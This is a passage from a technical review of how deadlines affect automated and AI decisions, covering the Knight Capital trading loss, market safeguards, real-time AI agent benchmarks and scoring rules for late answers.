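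Exchanges could largely end the races by collecting orders for a short time and then processing them together, as Budish and two other economists proposed in 2015. If an exchange did this every millisecond, a lead of 7 µs would matter only when a batch closed during those 7 µs, about 0.7% of the time.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital took about 45 minutes to stop a faulty program and lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

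Knight had written new code for the system that sent its customers' orders to the market. The code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. It reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked. When orders with that setting reached that server, it ran Power Peg.

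Power Peg filled a large order by sending out many small ones. It had originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight had moved the counter to another part of the program in 2005 without retesting Power Peg, so the function now sent orders indefinitely.

| Time (New York) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:01 | The system sends staff the first of 97 emails reporting the error "Power Peg disabled" |
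| 9:30 | The market opens, and the eighth server begins to flood it with orders; senior staff see a large position building up |
| 9:30 to about 10:15 | Staff look for the fault while the system keeps trading; they remove the new code from the other seven servers, which then start running Power Peg too |
| About 10:15 | The orders stop |

The system turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own and would have to buy back. Over the 45 minutes, it averaged about 1,500 trades and $2.5 million of unwanted positions a second, and the final loss averaged about $10 million a minute.

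The orders were wrong, and the correct decision, to stop, came too late. The evidence existed from 8:01, so the total delay was about two and a quarter hours, hardly any of it computing time. Faster trading computers would probably have increased the loss.

Several things kept the staff from acting sooner. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The main tool for monitoring risk showed the firm's positions but not its limits. It sounded no alarm and lagged when trading was heavy, so some of its reports were inaccurate. The unwanted shares also went into an account that held positions from several sources, so it was hard to see where they came from.

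Above all, Knight had no procedure that told staff when to disconnect a faulty system. They tried to find the cause first, although they could have cut the connection without knowing it. Disconnecting would have done some harm too, since the system normally handled at least 1% of all trading in US-listed shares. But customers can usually send their orders through another broker, and waiting was costing millions of dollars a minute.

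### Automatic limits

A US rule that might have prevented most of the loss was already in force. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5, which requires brokers to block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, and orders that look like errors or duplicates. Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case the SEC (2013) brought under the rule.

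In the European Union, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, sets similar requirements for firms that trade by algorithm. The UK kept a version of it after leaving the EU. Exchanges also halt trading themselves. Under rules that US exchanges introduced in 2013, all share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, falls 7% below the previous day's close. A 13% fall stops trading again, and a 20% fall ends it for the day.

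| Protection | When it acts | Does it need a person? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade check (Rule 15c3-5, RTS 6) | Before an order reaches the market | No |
| Execution throttle (RTS 6) | After a set number of repeated trades | Only to restart trading |
| Real-time alert (RTS 6) | Within 5 seconds of the event | Yes, to respond |
| Kill function (RTS 6) | Cancels unfilled orders "immediately" when used | Usually |
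| Market-wide halt (US exchanges) | When the index falls by 7%, 13% or 20% | No |

A pre-trade check has no deadline, because an order cannot go out until it passes the check. If the check is slow, the firm may lose a good trade, but a faulty order is still held back. Knight's monitoring did not hold orders back, so they kept going out until somebody intervened.

The Knight account that received the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million, but nothing enforced it. At the average rate, the account passed that limit in less than a second. An enforced firm-wide limit of, for example, $100 million would have stopped the orders after about 40 seconds. If Knight had then lost the same share of its positions as it eventually did, about 7%, it would have lost around $7 million.

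An alert after five seconds would have helped less, because staff would still have had to disconnect the system. If that had taken two minutes, Knight would have built up about $300 million of positions and lost roughly $20 million. RTS 6 requires staff to respond "as soon as possible" but sets no specific time limit.

A kill function cancels orders that nobody has accepted yet, but it cannot reverse completed trades or prevent the faulty program from sending new orders. RTS 6 therefore also requires arrangements for shutting down the algorithm. A market-wide halt would probably not have helped Knight, because it was buying some stocks and selling others, so the effects on the index would largely have cancelled out.

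### When is a trading loss a safety failure?

A firm that loses £2 because its cancellation came too late has suffered only a service failure under the test used for braking and robot arms, because the deadline did not come from a hazard. Aquilina and colleagues conclude that even the total cost of these races is too small for ordinary households to worry about, though it matters to large investors.

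Knight's case is harder to classify. The firm bore most of the damage, and other traders gained much of what it lost. But Knight's orders also moved prices. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading. As a result, some people unconnected to Knight got worse prices, and others got better ones. The SEC considers preventing such effects part of its rule's purpose, since brokers must control their risks so as not to endanger other traders or "the stability of the financial system".

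Disruption spread much further in the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices fell by 5 to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, the official report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, describes how an investor's program was selling $4.1 billion of futures contracts tied to the S&P 500. The program kept its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. As prices fell, other automated traders passed the same contracts rapidly back and forth. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster, although there were few real buyers. Economists still dispute how much of the crash the program caused.

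The futures exchange's automatic safeguard then stopped trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the futures price steadied and began to recover. A person could hardly have noticed the problem and decided to stop trading in time.

Many individual shares kept falling, partly because trading firms had programmed their own systems to pause when prices moved too far, so that staff could check what was happening. Together, these pauses left the market with very few buyers. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices that differed by at least 60% from those a few minutes earlier, some of them at a penny a share or less. A fallback that protects each firm can therefore harm the market as a whole. The exchange's five-second pause avoided this problem because it stopped buyers and sellers at the same time.

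Whether the flash crash was a safety failure depends on what counts as serious damage. Nobody was physically injured, and the exchanges later undid some of the damage by cancelling the most extreme trades. But many of those trades came from small investors who had no part in causing the crash, and the cancellations did not help people who had sold at prices that were bad but not extreme. A similar crash caused by AI systems would clearly count as a safety failure under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition of AI safety. It seems reasonable to treat a late stop as a safety failure when the damage spreads to people who did not choose the risk.

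### Language models as traders

Earlier tests of language models as traders mostly used historical data and ignored how long the models took to answer. *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a simulated exchange that gives faster models better prices. The simulation used Nvidia and Amazon share prices from one day in August 2024. Each model started with $10,000. Whenever the gap between buying and selling prices exceeded 2%, the model had to decide whether to trade.

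The researchers tested versions of Qwen2.5, an open language model, with 14 billion and 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They sped up the models by storing numbers less precisely, with fewer bits each, which can also make the answers worse.

| Parameters | Average bits per number | Response time | Return in one day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion | 16 | 1,302 ms | +17.2% |
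| 14 billion | 8 | 801 ms | +23.1% |
| 14 billion | 7.2 | 713 ms | +26.5% |
| 14 billion | 6.4 | 623 ms | +12.9% |
| 14 billion | 4 | 489 ms | 0% |
| 7 billion | 16 | 619 ms | −3.3% |
| 7 billion | 8 | 394 ms | −12.9% |
| 7 billion | 7.6 | 386 ms | −7.3% |

The larger model earned more as it became faster, until the loss of precision outweighed the gain in speed. The smaller model was faster but lost money in every version shown. Kang and colleagues point out that speed does not help a model that makes poor decisions and can even make it lose money faster. At 4 bits, the larger model no longer produced usable answers and presumably made no trades. It still did better than the smaller model, because doing nothing was harmless in this market.

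These returns are weak evidence about real trading. Kang and colleagues chose how much the price worsened with each millisecond of delay, so the reward for speed was partly their own assumption. Even the best version took 713 ms, about 100,000 times the typical winning margin in the London races, so a language model this slow could not compete in them.

Financial authorities are worried that language models could take over and speed up decisions that people now make in minutes or hours, even though the models are much slower than existing trading programs. At a February meeting recorded in the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), experts from banks, technology companies and universities said that this could leave too little time for kill switches and other safeguards to work. Some asked whether AI adds a new risk to those of existing trading algorithms, and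 others replied that its behaviour is less predictable. Members also warned that a kill switch might stop payments along with the faulty system, which would harm everyone waiting for money.

For now, trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research (Breeden, *Agents of change*, 2026). Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, thinks this could change quickly. She fears that many AI agents would react to the same event in the same way and make price swings larger. The Bank is helping to run simulations to find out which features of the agents cause this herding, and Breeden raised the possibility of market-wide kill switches. In November, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee also warned that autonomous AI could increase volatility and make it harder to find buyers and sellers when markets are under stress (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial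 AI*, 2026).

European regulators are applying the existing rules to AI. RTS 6 does not mention AI, but ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, expects firms to consider it in their annual self-assessments (Macfarlanes, *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence ESMA supervisory briefing*). Under ESMA's non-binding guidance, published in February 2026, trading is algorithmic if a computer sets even one detail of an order, such as its price, whether or not a person is also involved (JD Supra, *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU*). So if a language model proposes a price and a trader approves it, the firm still needs the pre-trade checks, the five-second alerts and the kill function.

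## How well do current AI models perform when the clock keeps running?

Most tests of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by taking one action after another, do not penalise slow answers. The test program shows the model a screen, waits for it to choose an action, carries out the action and shows the next screen. A model that takes a minute to answer scores as well as one that takes a second, as long as both choose correctly.

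In *One Step, Four Clocks*, Chen and Wang (2026) asked a language model, Qwen3.8-27B, to click a button in a notification that disappeared after 4 s. The model picked the right button but took 5.3 s, so it failed every trial. When the notification stayed open until the model responded, it succeeded in every trial.

Chen and Wang also compared 21 earlier benchmarks for agents that operate websites, phones and desktop software. A late action can lower the score in only four of them, and the time limit is optional in one of those. *System1-Arena* (2026) reports that most benchmarks for text games, customer support and coding also pause while the model decides.

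It makes sense to pause the clock while a model answers, because the test then measures what the model can work out, and a busy server or slow network can't spoil the result. That is usually what matters for writing a program or a proof. But the score doesn't show whether the model would meet a deadline.

### Three clocks

Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Realtime-Bench*, ran the same tasks on three different clocks:

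| Clock | What moves the scene on while the model thinks | What the score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Paused clock | Nothing | Whether the model can choose well with unlimited time |
| Wall clock | Real time | Whether the model acts in time on its present servers |
| Token clock | The amount of text the model generates | Whether the model would act in time at a fixed writing speed |

The wall clock and the token clock are both running clocks. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one, and the token clock charges simulated time for each token, including those in the model's hidden reasoning:

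delay = *n* / (*B* × *f*)

Here *n* is the number of tokens the model generates before it commits to an action, *f* is the number of images it could receive per simulated second, and *B* is the number of tokens it can generate in the time between two images. Tang and colleagues set *f* to 1 and *B* to 64, so generating 64 tokens takes one simulated second. A model that generates 160 tokens therefore acts 2.5 s after the image it is responding to.

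The two running clocks can give quite different delays. In a board game with a limit of 10 s per move, Gemini 3.8 Flash kept rechecking its coordinates and generated 1,501 tokens before its first move. This took 12.52 s of real time, so the model ran out of time. The token clock, at 64 tokens per second, would have counted about 23.5 s.

The token clock gives the same delay on any hardware, which makes tests easier to repeat. But it leaves out the time for reading images, waiting for a server and sending data. It also assigns the same delay per token to a large, slow model as to a small, fast one.

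### Earlier tests

Besides their trading simulation, Kang and colleagues had language models play the fighting game Street Fighter against each other. Agents that responded 20% faster consistently beat slower ones. The game needs little strategy, so even small models did well if they were quick.

Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, introduced Real-Time Reasoning Gym, a set of three games that already used tokens as a clock. The game moved on after a fixed number of tokens, and an agent that had not answered by then kept going in the same direction or stood still. The researchers compared two kinds of agent on a scale from 0 to 1:

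- A planning agent, which could think for as long as it liked, fell from 0.92 to 0.05 when the time per step shrank from 32,000 tokens to 4,000.
- A reactive agent, which limited its thinking so that it could answer at every step, coped with the faster pace. But its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games became harder.

The researchers warn against using such scores to compare different models, partly because models divide text into tokens differently.

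*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a simulated smartphone. In one timed task, the agent had to ask colleagues who would order a cab, and order one itself if nobody replied within three minutes. GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, a setting that makes it think longer, completed 0% of the timed tasks. When its thinking took no simulated time, it completed 34.4%.

With the clock running, GPT-5 completed 5.2% of the timed tasks with minimal effort and 2.3% with low effort. It did better with more effort on tasks that required a long series of changes but had no such time limits, completing 31.9% with minimal effort, 52.7% with low and 69.2% with high.

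### Realtime-Bench

Tang and colleagues tested 12 newer models on 50 tasks, 30 on mock websites and 20 in games. In one web task, the model had to win a live auction without bidding more than $3,600. In one game, it had to steer a snake to five apples. The models received a screenshot once a second, with the buttons and other controls marked.

GPT-6 Astra had the best single run when timed by the wall clock, scoring 44%. With high reasoning effort, it averaged about 43% over three runs and completed the same 36% of tasks in all three.

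The researchers ran six of the models on all three clocks. The table shows the share of tasks that two of them completed:

| Model and reasoning effort | Paused clock | Token clock | Wall clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, low | 62% | 44% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 5, high | 70% | 30% | 14% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 60% | 54% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | 70% | 34% | 24% |

With high effort, both Opus and Gemini could complete 70% of the tasks if the scene waited. On the wall clock, success rates fell to 12.7% for Opus and 24.7% for Gemini. These are averages over three runs, so one bad run doesn't explain the drop. Both models did better on the token clock, which suggests that delays this clock doesn't count, such as waiting for servers, caused part of the loss.

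Tang and colleagues then had GPT-6 Astra review the failed wall-clock attempts and name a main cause for each. It did so for 2,326 of them and attributed 41% to problems with timing:

- In 19%, the model thought for too long.
- In 13%, it acted when it should have waited, or waited when it should have acted. In a driving game, for example, Astra saw a gap in the road with free space to the right, waited for a second and crashed.
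- In 9%, it missed a change or relied on old information. In a booking task, GPT-5.6 Sol closed a cancelled cruise but left it open to customers when an update made it bookable again.

Only the first group consists purely of failures from slow thinking. But another 20.6% of the failures were unfinished attempts with no more specific cause, including some that the model couldn't finish because servers were slow. The share of failures due to slow answers may therefore be well above 19%. The labels are also uncertain because an AI model assigned them, sometimes to its own attempts.

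### People and models

For comparison, 27 people attempted the same tasks with a mouse and keyboard, making five attempts at each task in total. They completed 72.0% of their attempts at the games, while the best model completed 31.7%. But they completed only 7.3% of their attempts at the web tasks, where Astra completed 52.2%.

People acted every 0.87 s on average, compared with every 2.9 to 11.1 s for the models, which helps explain why people did better in the games. The web tasks had detailed and unfamiliar rules. People could read the instructions for as long as they liked before starting, but Tang and colleagues think people still needed more time than the models to understand the rules. People completed about 33% of the 50 tasks overall, fewer than Astra. Whoever reacts faster therefore does not always do better under a running clock, because some timed tasks allow several seconds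 for each action but require a lot of reading and planning.

### RealtimeBench

*The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced a separate benchmark with almost the same name, RealtimeBench. It has 180 tasks in six types of game, including Mario, Snake and Tetris. Models read a text description of the game and choose from a list of legal actions. Scores run from 0 to 100 and measure progress through a game, unlike the percentages from Tang and colleagues, which are success rates.

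Pan and colleagues compared GPT-6.1-sol, which took about 19 s per response, with Jev, which took about 0.5 s. Jev is a decision model, which scores a set of options instead of writing text. When the games paused, GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of the six. When the games kept running, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 1.51 and Jev averaged 13.51.

In Snake, GPT-6.1-sol typically took 14 seconds to respond, and the snake moved 21 squares in that time. Its score was equivalent to eating about 36 pieces of food per game with the clock paused, but only one piece every ten games with the clock running.

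A much shorter delay can also be fatal. In one game of Snake, turning left was safe when the model received the description. The snake moved one square every 667 ms, but the model took 824 ms to answer, so it missed the intended move by 157 ms. The turn took effect on the next move, about 1.3 s after the observation. By then the snake was one square further down, where turning left led into a decoy that killed it.

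This was a stale answer, but "left" was still a legal move, so the program carried it out.

### Why speed alone is not enough

Jev scored far higher than GPT-6.1-sol when the clock kept running, but its score of 13.51 out of 100 is still poor. Pan and colleagues tested 13 models, and the best, StartLux 27B, averaged 16.62 and took 0.82 s per response. JevK5 4B took only 0.25 s but scored 7.42.

Tang and colleagues found something similar. Their fastest model, a version of Jev, took 0.47 s per decision but had an average success rate of only 12% under wall-clock timing. This figure seems to count the 20 games as failures, although Jev attempted only the web tasks. Its success rate on those tasks alone would be about 20%, still far below the 52.2% of Astra, which took about 4 s per decision.

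*Why Are GUI Agents Correct but Late?* (2026) tested the role of speed more directly, in tasks where the agent had to act within a short window such as 600 ms. Agents typically worked out the right action after the window had closed. Preparing responses in advance helped as long as it was possible to list the right ones beforehand, but a fast model that could not prepare a valid set did not benefit.

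An agent can also meet its deadline and still fail. Chen and Wang had a model click a balloon that drifted across the screen. The model clicked before time ran out, but at the balloon's old position, so its success rate fell from 100% with the clock paused to 0% with the clock running. When the software replaced the old position with the latest one just before the click, the model hit the balloon every time, with no change in its response time.

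### When does more reasoning help?

In the tests by Tang and colleagues, more reasoning improved all six models' results on the paused clock. On the token clock, it lowered Claude Opus 5's score from 44% to 30% but raised Kimi K3's from 24% to 36%. Extra reasoning can lead to a better choice but also delays the action, and which effect is larger depends on the model and the task.

Tang and colleagues also describe the effect on the wall clock as mixed, but their full results are less favourable to reasoning. Of the nine models tested at both low and high reasoning effort, six did worse at high effort, averaged over three runs, and the other three improved by less than 1.5 percentage points. With only 50 tasks, gains that small could easily be due to chance.

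Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Gym-Anything-RT*, show how the value of reasoning depends on the time available. They had coding agents build 100 small visual games and then ran the same games at different speeds. The table shows the share that GPT-6 Astra solved:

| Speed of the game | Low reasoning effort | Very high reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 8% | 9% |
| 64 times slower | 42% | 57% |
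| Paused while the model thinks | 58% | 75% |

The extra reasoning made almost no difference at normal speed, but it added 15 to 17 percentage points when the game was slow or paused. Slowing the games improved the scores so much that Aggarwal and Welleck consider speed the main obstacle for the strongest models. Weaker models also face other obstacles. GPT-6 Luna, for example, solved an average of only about 30% of the games across five difficulty levels, even when they paused.

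Astra solved 31% of the games at normal speed when it could write programs to act for it, up from 9% without them. In one game, it had to type a code on a keyboard whose keys kept moving, so it wrote a script that found each key in the image and clicked it within 200 ms. One of the researchers, who had not seen the games before, solved 9 of 20 randomly chosen games.

Models may also reason for too long because they learned in settings where nothing changed while they reasoned. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on versions of Snake and Frogger that paused while it reasoned. Its reward was at least 97% lower under the greatest time pressure than under the least. Training with the clock running greatly reduced such losses.

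### Do these results apply to hazardous work?

The success rates depend on how fast the designers made each game. Astra solved 9% of the games at one speed and 57% of the same games at another. A success rate in Snake is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would perform in a factory or a hospital, where the deadlines are different.

The response times are more informative than the game scores. Astra took about 4 s per decision in the tests by Tang and colleagues, and typically 4.9 s per driving command when it controlled a real car in DrivingBench. Either delay is too long for a car that has 450 ms to start braking for a van, but a few seconds would hardly matter for a sepsis alert, where staff may have hours.

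The tests also simplify the work in ways that could overstate or understate how well the models would perform in practice. Pan and colleagues supply a text description, which spares the model the time and errors of interpreting images. Tang and colleagues do not count the time a click takes, but they show the model only one image a second, so it can miss a brief event even if it processes each image instantly. A car at 50 km/h travels about 14 m between images.

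These tests also let the model control the game directly, whereas designers of physical systems usually give a language model a less urgent job. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in control systems, describes designs in which the model only adjusts the settings of a conventional controller. If the model is late, the controller keeps running the machine with the previous settings.

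*When Do LLM Agents Help?* (2026) uses such a design to schedule computing tasks for automated vehicles. The language model took 3.0 s per call on average, far too slow to decide on each task, so it only adjusted the scheduler's rules occasionally. A model that fails at Snake could still be useful in this role. If the conventional part works properly, a late answer from the model might make the schedule less efficient but would not stop the scheduler.

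Even a perfect score in these tests would not show that a model is safe. A model that fails 2% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of completing all 50 of Tang and colleagues' tasks in all three runs (150 successes in a row), if its failures were independent. Many hazardous jobs need a much lower failure rate. The tests are better at showing that a model is too slow for a job than at showing that it is reliable enough.

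Stronger evidence would have to come from real equipment, and little exists so far. *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* (2026) reviews nine uses of language models related to manufacturing. Researchers evaluated eight in simulations without hard time limits and tested the ninth on physical hardware, but not on a manufacturing task.

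## How should an evaluation count a late answer?

A timed test records when each answer arrives, but its designers still have to decide how much credit to give a late answer. Their choice can determine which of two systems scores higher.

### Four scoring rules

Suppose an alarm goes off at a pumping station in six incidents, and each time two systems must decide within 2 seconds whether to shut down a pump.

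| Incident | Careful system | Quick system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | right, 1.2 s | right, 0.5 s |
| 2 | right, 1.6 s | right, 0.6 s |
| 3 | wrong, 1.8 s | right, 0.5 s |
| 4 | right, 2.2 s | right, 0.7 s |
| 5 | right, 2.4 s | wrong, 0.6 s |
| 6 | right, 2.6 s | wrong, 0.8 s |

Four common scoring rules give these results:

| Scoring rule | Careful system | Quick system | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|
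| Accuracy, ignoring time | 83% | 67% | careful |
| Miss rate (lower is better) | 50% | 0% | quick |
| Accuracy, with late answers marked wrong | 33% | 67% | quick |
| Value that declines with time | 73% | 67% | careful |

Under the last rule, a right answer is worth 1 until the deadline and then steadily loses value until it is worth nothing at 4 s. The careful system's three late answers are therefore worth 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7.

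The miss rate is a poor score by itself, because a system that guesses instantly never misses a deadline. Marking late answers wrong suits a firm deadline, while gradually reducing their value suits a soft one. With the gradual method, the result depends on how fast the value declines. If a right answer were worth nothing after 3 s instead of 4 s, the careful system would score 63% and the quick one would score higher. The designers therefore need evidence of how quickly delay causes harm.

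None of these rules suits a hard deadline, because the lowest score they allow is zero, even though missing the deadline may do harm. As with the robot arm, the amount of harm depends on the fallback. Barazandeh and colleagues therefore recommend scoring the action the system carries out, which may be the fallback, instead of the model's answer.

### Streaming accuracy

Some systems have no single deadline. A car's vision software, for example, has to keep track of everything around the car all the time. Li and colleagues designed a score called streaming accuracy for such software. It compares each output with the world while the output is in use, not with the image the software processed.

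The test plays a recorded video at normal speed. At each frame, it compares the latest output the software has finished with the true positions of all objects at that moment. Any ordinary single-image error measure can then turn these comparisons into a score.

Suppose frames arrive every 33 ms and the software needs 50 ms to process each one. When frame 2 arrives, the software is still processing frame 1. When frame 3 arrives, the latest output describes frame 1, which is now 67 ms old. *Real-time Object Detection for Streaming Perception* (2022) illustrates the same pattern. A car that crosses the image at 300 pixels a second moves 20 pixels in those 67 ms. If the car is 40 pixels wide, its predicted and true outlines share a third of their combined area. Detection tests commonly require at least half, so the output counts as an error even if it was perfect for frame 1.

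Li and colleagues tried this on videos of city driving at 30 frames a second. Average precision, a standard detection score from 0 to 100, fell from 38.0 in an ordinary test to 6.2 in the streaming test. Tracking objects, forecasting their movements and choosing more carefully which frames to process raised the score to 17.8. Simulating an unlimited number of graphics processors raised it only to 20.3, because each image still took time to process.

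With this method, evaluators don't have to choose how fast an answer loses value, because that follows from how much the scene changes. For example, an outline of a parked car, seen from another parked car, is still correct a second later. Evaluators can also allow for planning and braking time by comparing each output with the world slightly later than *t*. *Towards Latency-Aware 3D Streaming Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2025) extends the method to positions in three dimensions and to delays that vary at random.

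However, streaming accuracy does not measure harm. Misplacing a pedestrian on a distant pavement can lower the score as much as misplacing one stepping in front of the car.

### The PhysioNet sepsis score

A video shows how quickly a scene changes, but no recording shows how quickly a sepsis warning loses its value. The organisers of a 2019 competition in sepsis prediction, the PhysioNet challenge, therefore had to choose a curve. Reyna, Josef and colleagues (2020), in *Early Prediction of Sepsis From Clinical Data*, describe how they scored a yes-or-no prediction for every hour of each patient's stay. Mohammad, Arunachalam and colleagues (2024), in *Early Prediction of Onset of Sepsis in Clinical Setting*, give the values:

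| Patient | Prediction | Score for that hour |
|---|---|---|
| Develops sepsis | yes | −0.05 if very early; positive from 12 hours before onset to 3 hours after, with a peak of 1 at 6 hours before |
| Develops sepsis | no | 0 until 6 hours before onset, then increasingly negative, down to −2 |
| Does not develop sepsis | yes | −0.05 |
| Does not develop sepsis | no | 0 |

The organisers added up the scores for all hours and patients. They then rescaled the total so that the best possible algorithm scores 1 and an algorithm that never warns scores 0. PhysioNet's *Early Prediction of Sepsis from Clinical Data* (2019) gives the formula:

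normalised score = (total − total without warnings) / (best possible total − total without warnings)

For a single patient with sepsis, assuming the hourly scores change in straight lines, an algorithm that warns from 12 hours before onset until 3 hours after scores 1. If it starts 6 hours before onset instead, it scores 0.86, and if it starts at onset, it still scores 0.42. The organisers defined onset as the rise in organ failure or the first sign that clinicians suspected infection, whichever came first. An algorithm can therefore get a substantial score for warnings that come no earlier than the clinicians' own suspicion.

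At the two hospital systems whose data the teams had trained on, the algorithms ranked similarly by this score and by AUROC, with correlations of 0.79 and 0.84. At a third system, whose data the teams had never seen, the two rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05.

The choice of score also affects how readily a model should warn. Mohammad and colleagues tested their model at nine alert thresholds. The PhysioNet score was highest at the lowest threshold, where 47% of flagged patients had sepsis. F1, a common score that ignores timing and combines the share of cases found with the share of flags that are right, was highest at a threshold where 84% of flagged patients had sepsis. The PhysioNet score favours frequent warnings because it can penalise an hour without a needed warning 40 times as heavily as an hour of false alarm. That ratio may not suit a ward with few nurses,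 and Reyna and colleagues note that hospitals can choose their own values.

### Why accuracy and punctuality cannot simply be multiplied

Multiplying a system's accuracy by its punctuality can give the wrong share of answers that were both right and on time. The careful system at the pumping station was right in 83% of incidents and on time in 50%, and the product of those rates is about 42%. It was both right and on time in only 33%, because all its late answers were right and one of its punctual answers was wrong.

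The size of this error follows from a short calculation. Let *p* be the share of answers that arrive on time, *a* the average value of the punctual answers and *b* the average value of the late ones. If late answers are discarded, then:

- the average value of all answers is *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*;
- multiplying this by the on-time share predicts *p*[*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*];
- the value actually delivered is *pa*, because only the punctual answers count.

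Subtracting the delivered value from the prediction gives:

error = *p*(1 − *p*)(*b* − *a*)

This error is the covariance between punctuality and value, which measures how far the two rise and fall together, with its sign reversed. It is zero if late and punctual answers are equally valuable on average, or if all answers are on time. If some answers are unusable for reasons other than lateness, *p*, *a* and *b* describe only the remaining answers, and the error has to be multiplied by their share of the total.

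Barazandeh and colleagues measure value as the gain over the fallback, so an answer that matches the fallback is worth nothing. In their example, half of the answers arrive on time. On-time answers gain 0.05 on average and late ones 0.35, so the overall average is 0.2. Multiplying that average by the half that arrive on time predicts a gain of 0.1 per decision, but the system delivers only 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025. The prediction is too high by 0.075, which matches the formula's result of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.30.

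They then tested this on the simulated laboratory samples described earlier. Claude Haiku 5.5 made 1,200 new accept-or-reject decisions twice, once directly and once in a mode that let it reason first. Each request had a 60 s limit. The researchers recorded when each answer arrived, then calculated what the results would have been if every answer later than 2.1 s had been replaced by a rejection.

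| | Direct answers | Answers with reasoning allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Share on time | 96% | 45% |
| Average gain of all answers | 0.050 | 0.161 |
| Gain predicted by multiplying | 0.048 | 0.073 |
| Gain delivered | 0.049 | 0.023 |

Multiplying made the reasoning mode look about 50% better than direct answers, although it delivered less than half as much. About 96% of the reasoning mode's on-time answers contained no reasoning at all. Answers with more than 400 tokens of reasoning gained 0.53 on average, but none arrived within 2.1 s.

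Part of the error came from mixing different kinds of cases. When the researchers compared only similar cases, multiplying still predicted a gain of 0.047 for the reasoning mode, about twice the actual gain. The overestimate was 0.024 per decision (95% confidence interval 0.017 to 0.032).

A repeat with 300 new decisions found a similar overstatement of 0.019. This time, though, the reasoning mode delivered slightly more than direct answers, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiments are therefore good evidence that multiplying gives the wrong value, but not that direct answers are better at this deadline. They also can't show whether reasoning made the late answers valuable or whether difficult cases took longer and offered more to gain.

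Multiplying can also understate the advantage of reasoning. It did so at deadlines of 4 and 6 s when Barazandeh and colleagues rescored the same answers with acceptance as the fallback.

A wrong estimate does not always lead to a wrong choice. A further test with four models compared the model and mode that each method chose for 42 combinations of deadline and sample value. The net value differed between the two methods in only four combinations. Multiplying may therefore be good enough for choosing between systems whose values differ widely, but not for estimating how much a system will achieve.

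### The effect of a busy server

The share of punctual answers also depends on how many people or machines are using the model. Barazandeh and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, on one graphics processor and sent it either 8 or 56 requests at once. Answers were due within 45 s. These results are for answers with reasoning:

| | 8 requests | 56 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and on time | 79.2% | 1.4% |
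| Average time to arrive | 39.4 s | 87.4 s |
| Speed of each answer | 36 tokens per second | 17 tokens per second |
| Total output of the server | 140 tokens per second | 438 tokens per second |

Each answer took more than twice as long, even though the server's total output tripled. An operator who looked only at total output would have thought the server was working better. Most of the extra 48 s came from slower token generation, and about 8 s passed before the first token appeared. Direct answers were seven tokens long and all arrived on time under both loads.

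All the requests in this test arrived at the same moment, which is harsher than ordinary use. Still, an on-time rate measured on a nearly idle server can be badly wrong for a busy one.

### Was the answer late, or was it bad?

When a system does badly under time pressure, its developers need to know whether its answers were late or bad, because a faster system may fix late answers, while bad answers call for better training. *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) separated the two causes. The researchers preregistered the study, meaning they fixed their predictions and analysis before collecting the data.

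They used the shooting game Doom, which ran at 35 steps a second without waiting for the player, and compared the share of shots that hit an enemy:

- A script that knew the enemies' exact positions and acted at once hit with 95.5% of its shots.
- The same script hit with 86.8% when it had to wait before each action for as long as a neural network took to answer.
- The neural network itself, which the researchers had trained to imitate the script, hit with 80.0%.

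Waiting therefore caused a loss of 8.7 percentage points, and the network's poorer decisions caused another 6.8. The researchers then repeated the test on another computer with a different set of games. This time waiting caused no measurable loss, but the poorer decisions still caused a loss of 5.6 points. The network typically needed only about 2 ms per decision, but on the first computer 7 to 9% of the game's steps usually passed without a new decision, compared with less than 0.1% on the second. Most of the apparent loss from slow decisions thus came from the computer that ran the test.

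A common shortcut is to pause the game for each decision, measure how long the decision takes and convert the delay into whole game steps. Here a step lasted 29 ms, so this method counted a 2 ms decision as no delay and missed its effect. The network's hit rate was 98.6% by this method, but 83.8% when the same games ran without pauses.

### A conveyor with a 400 ms deadline

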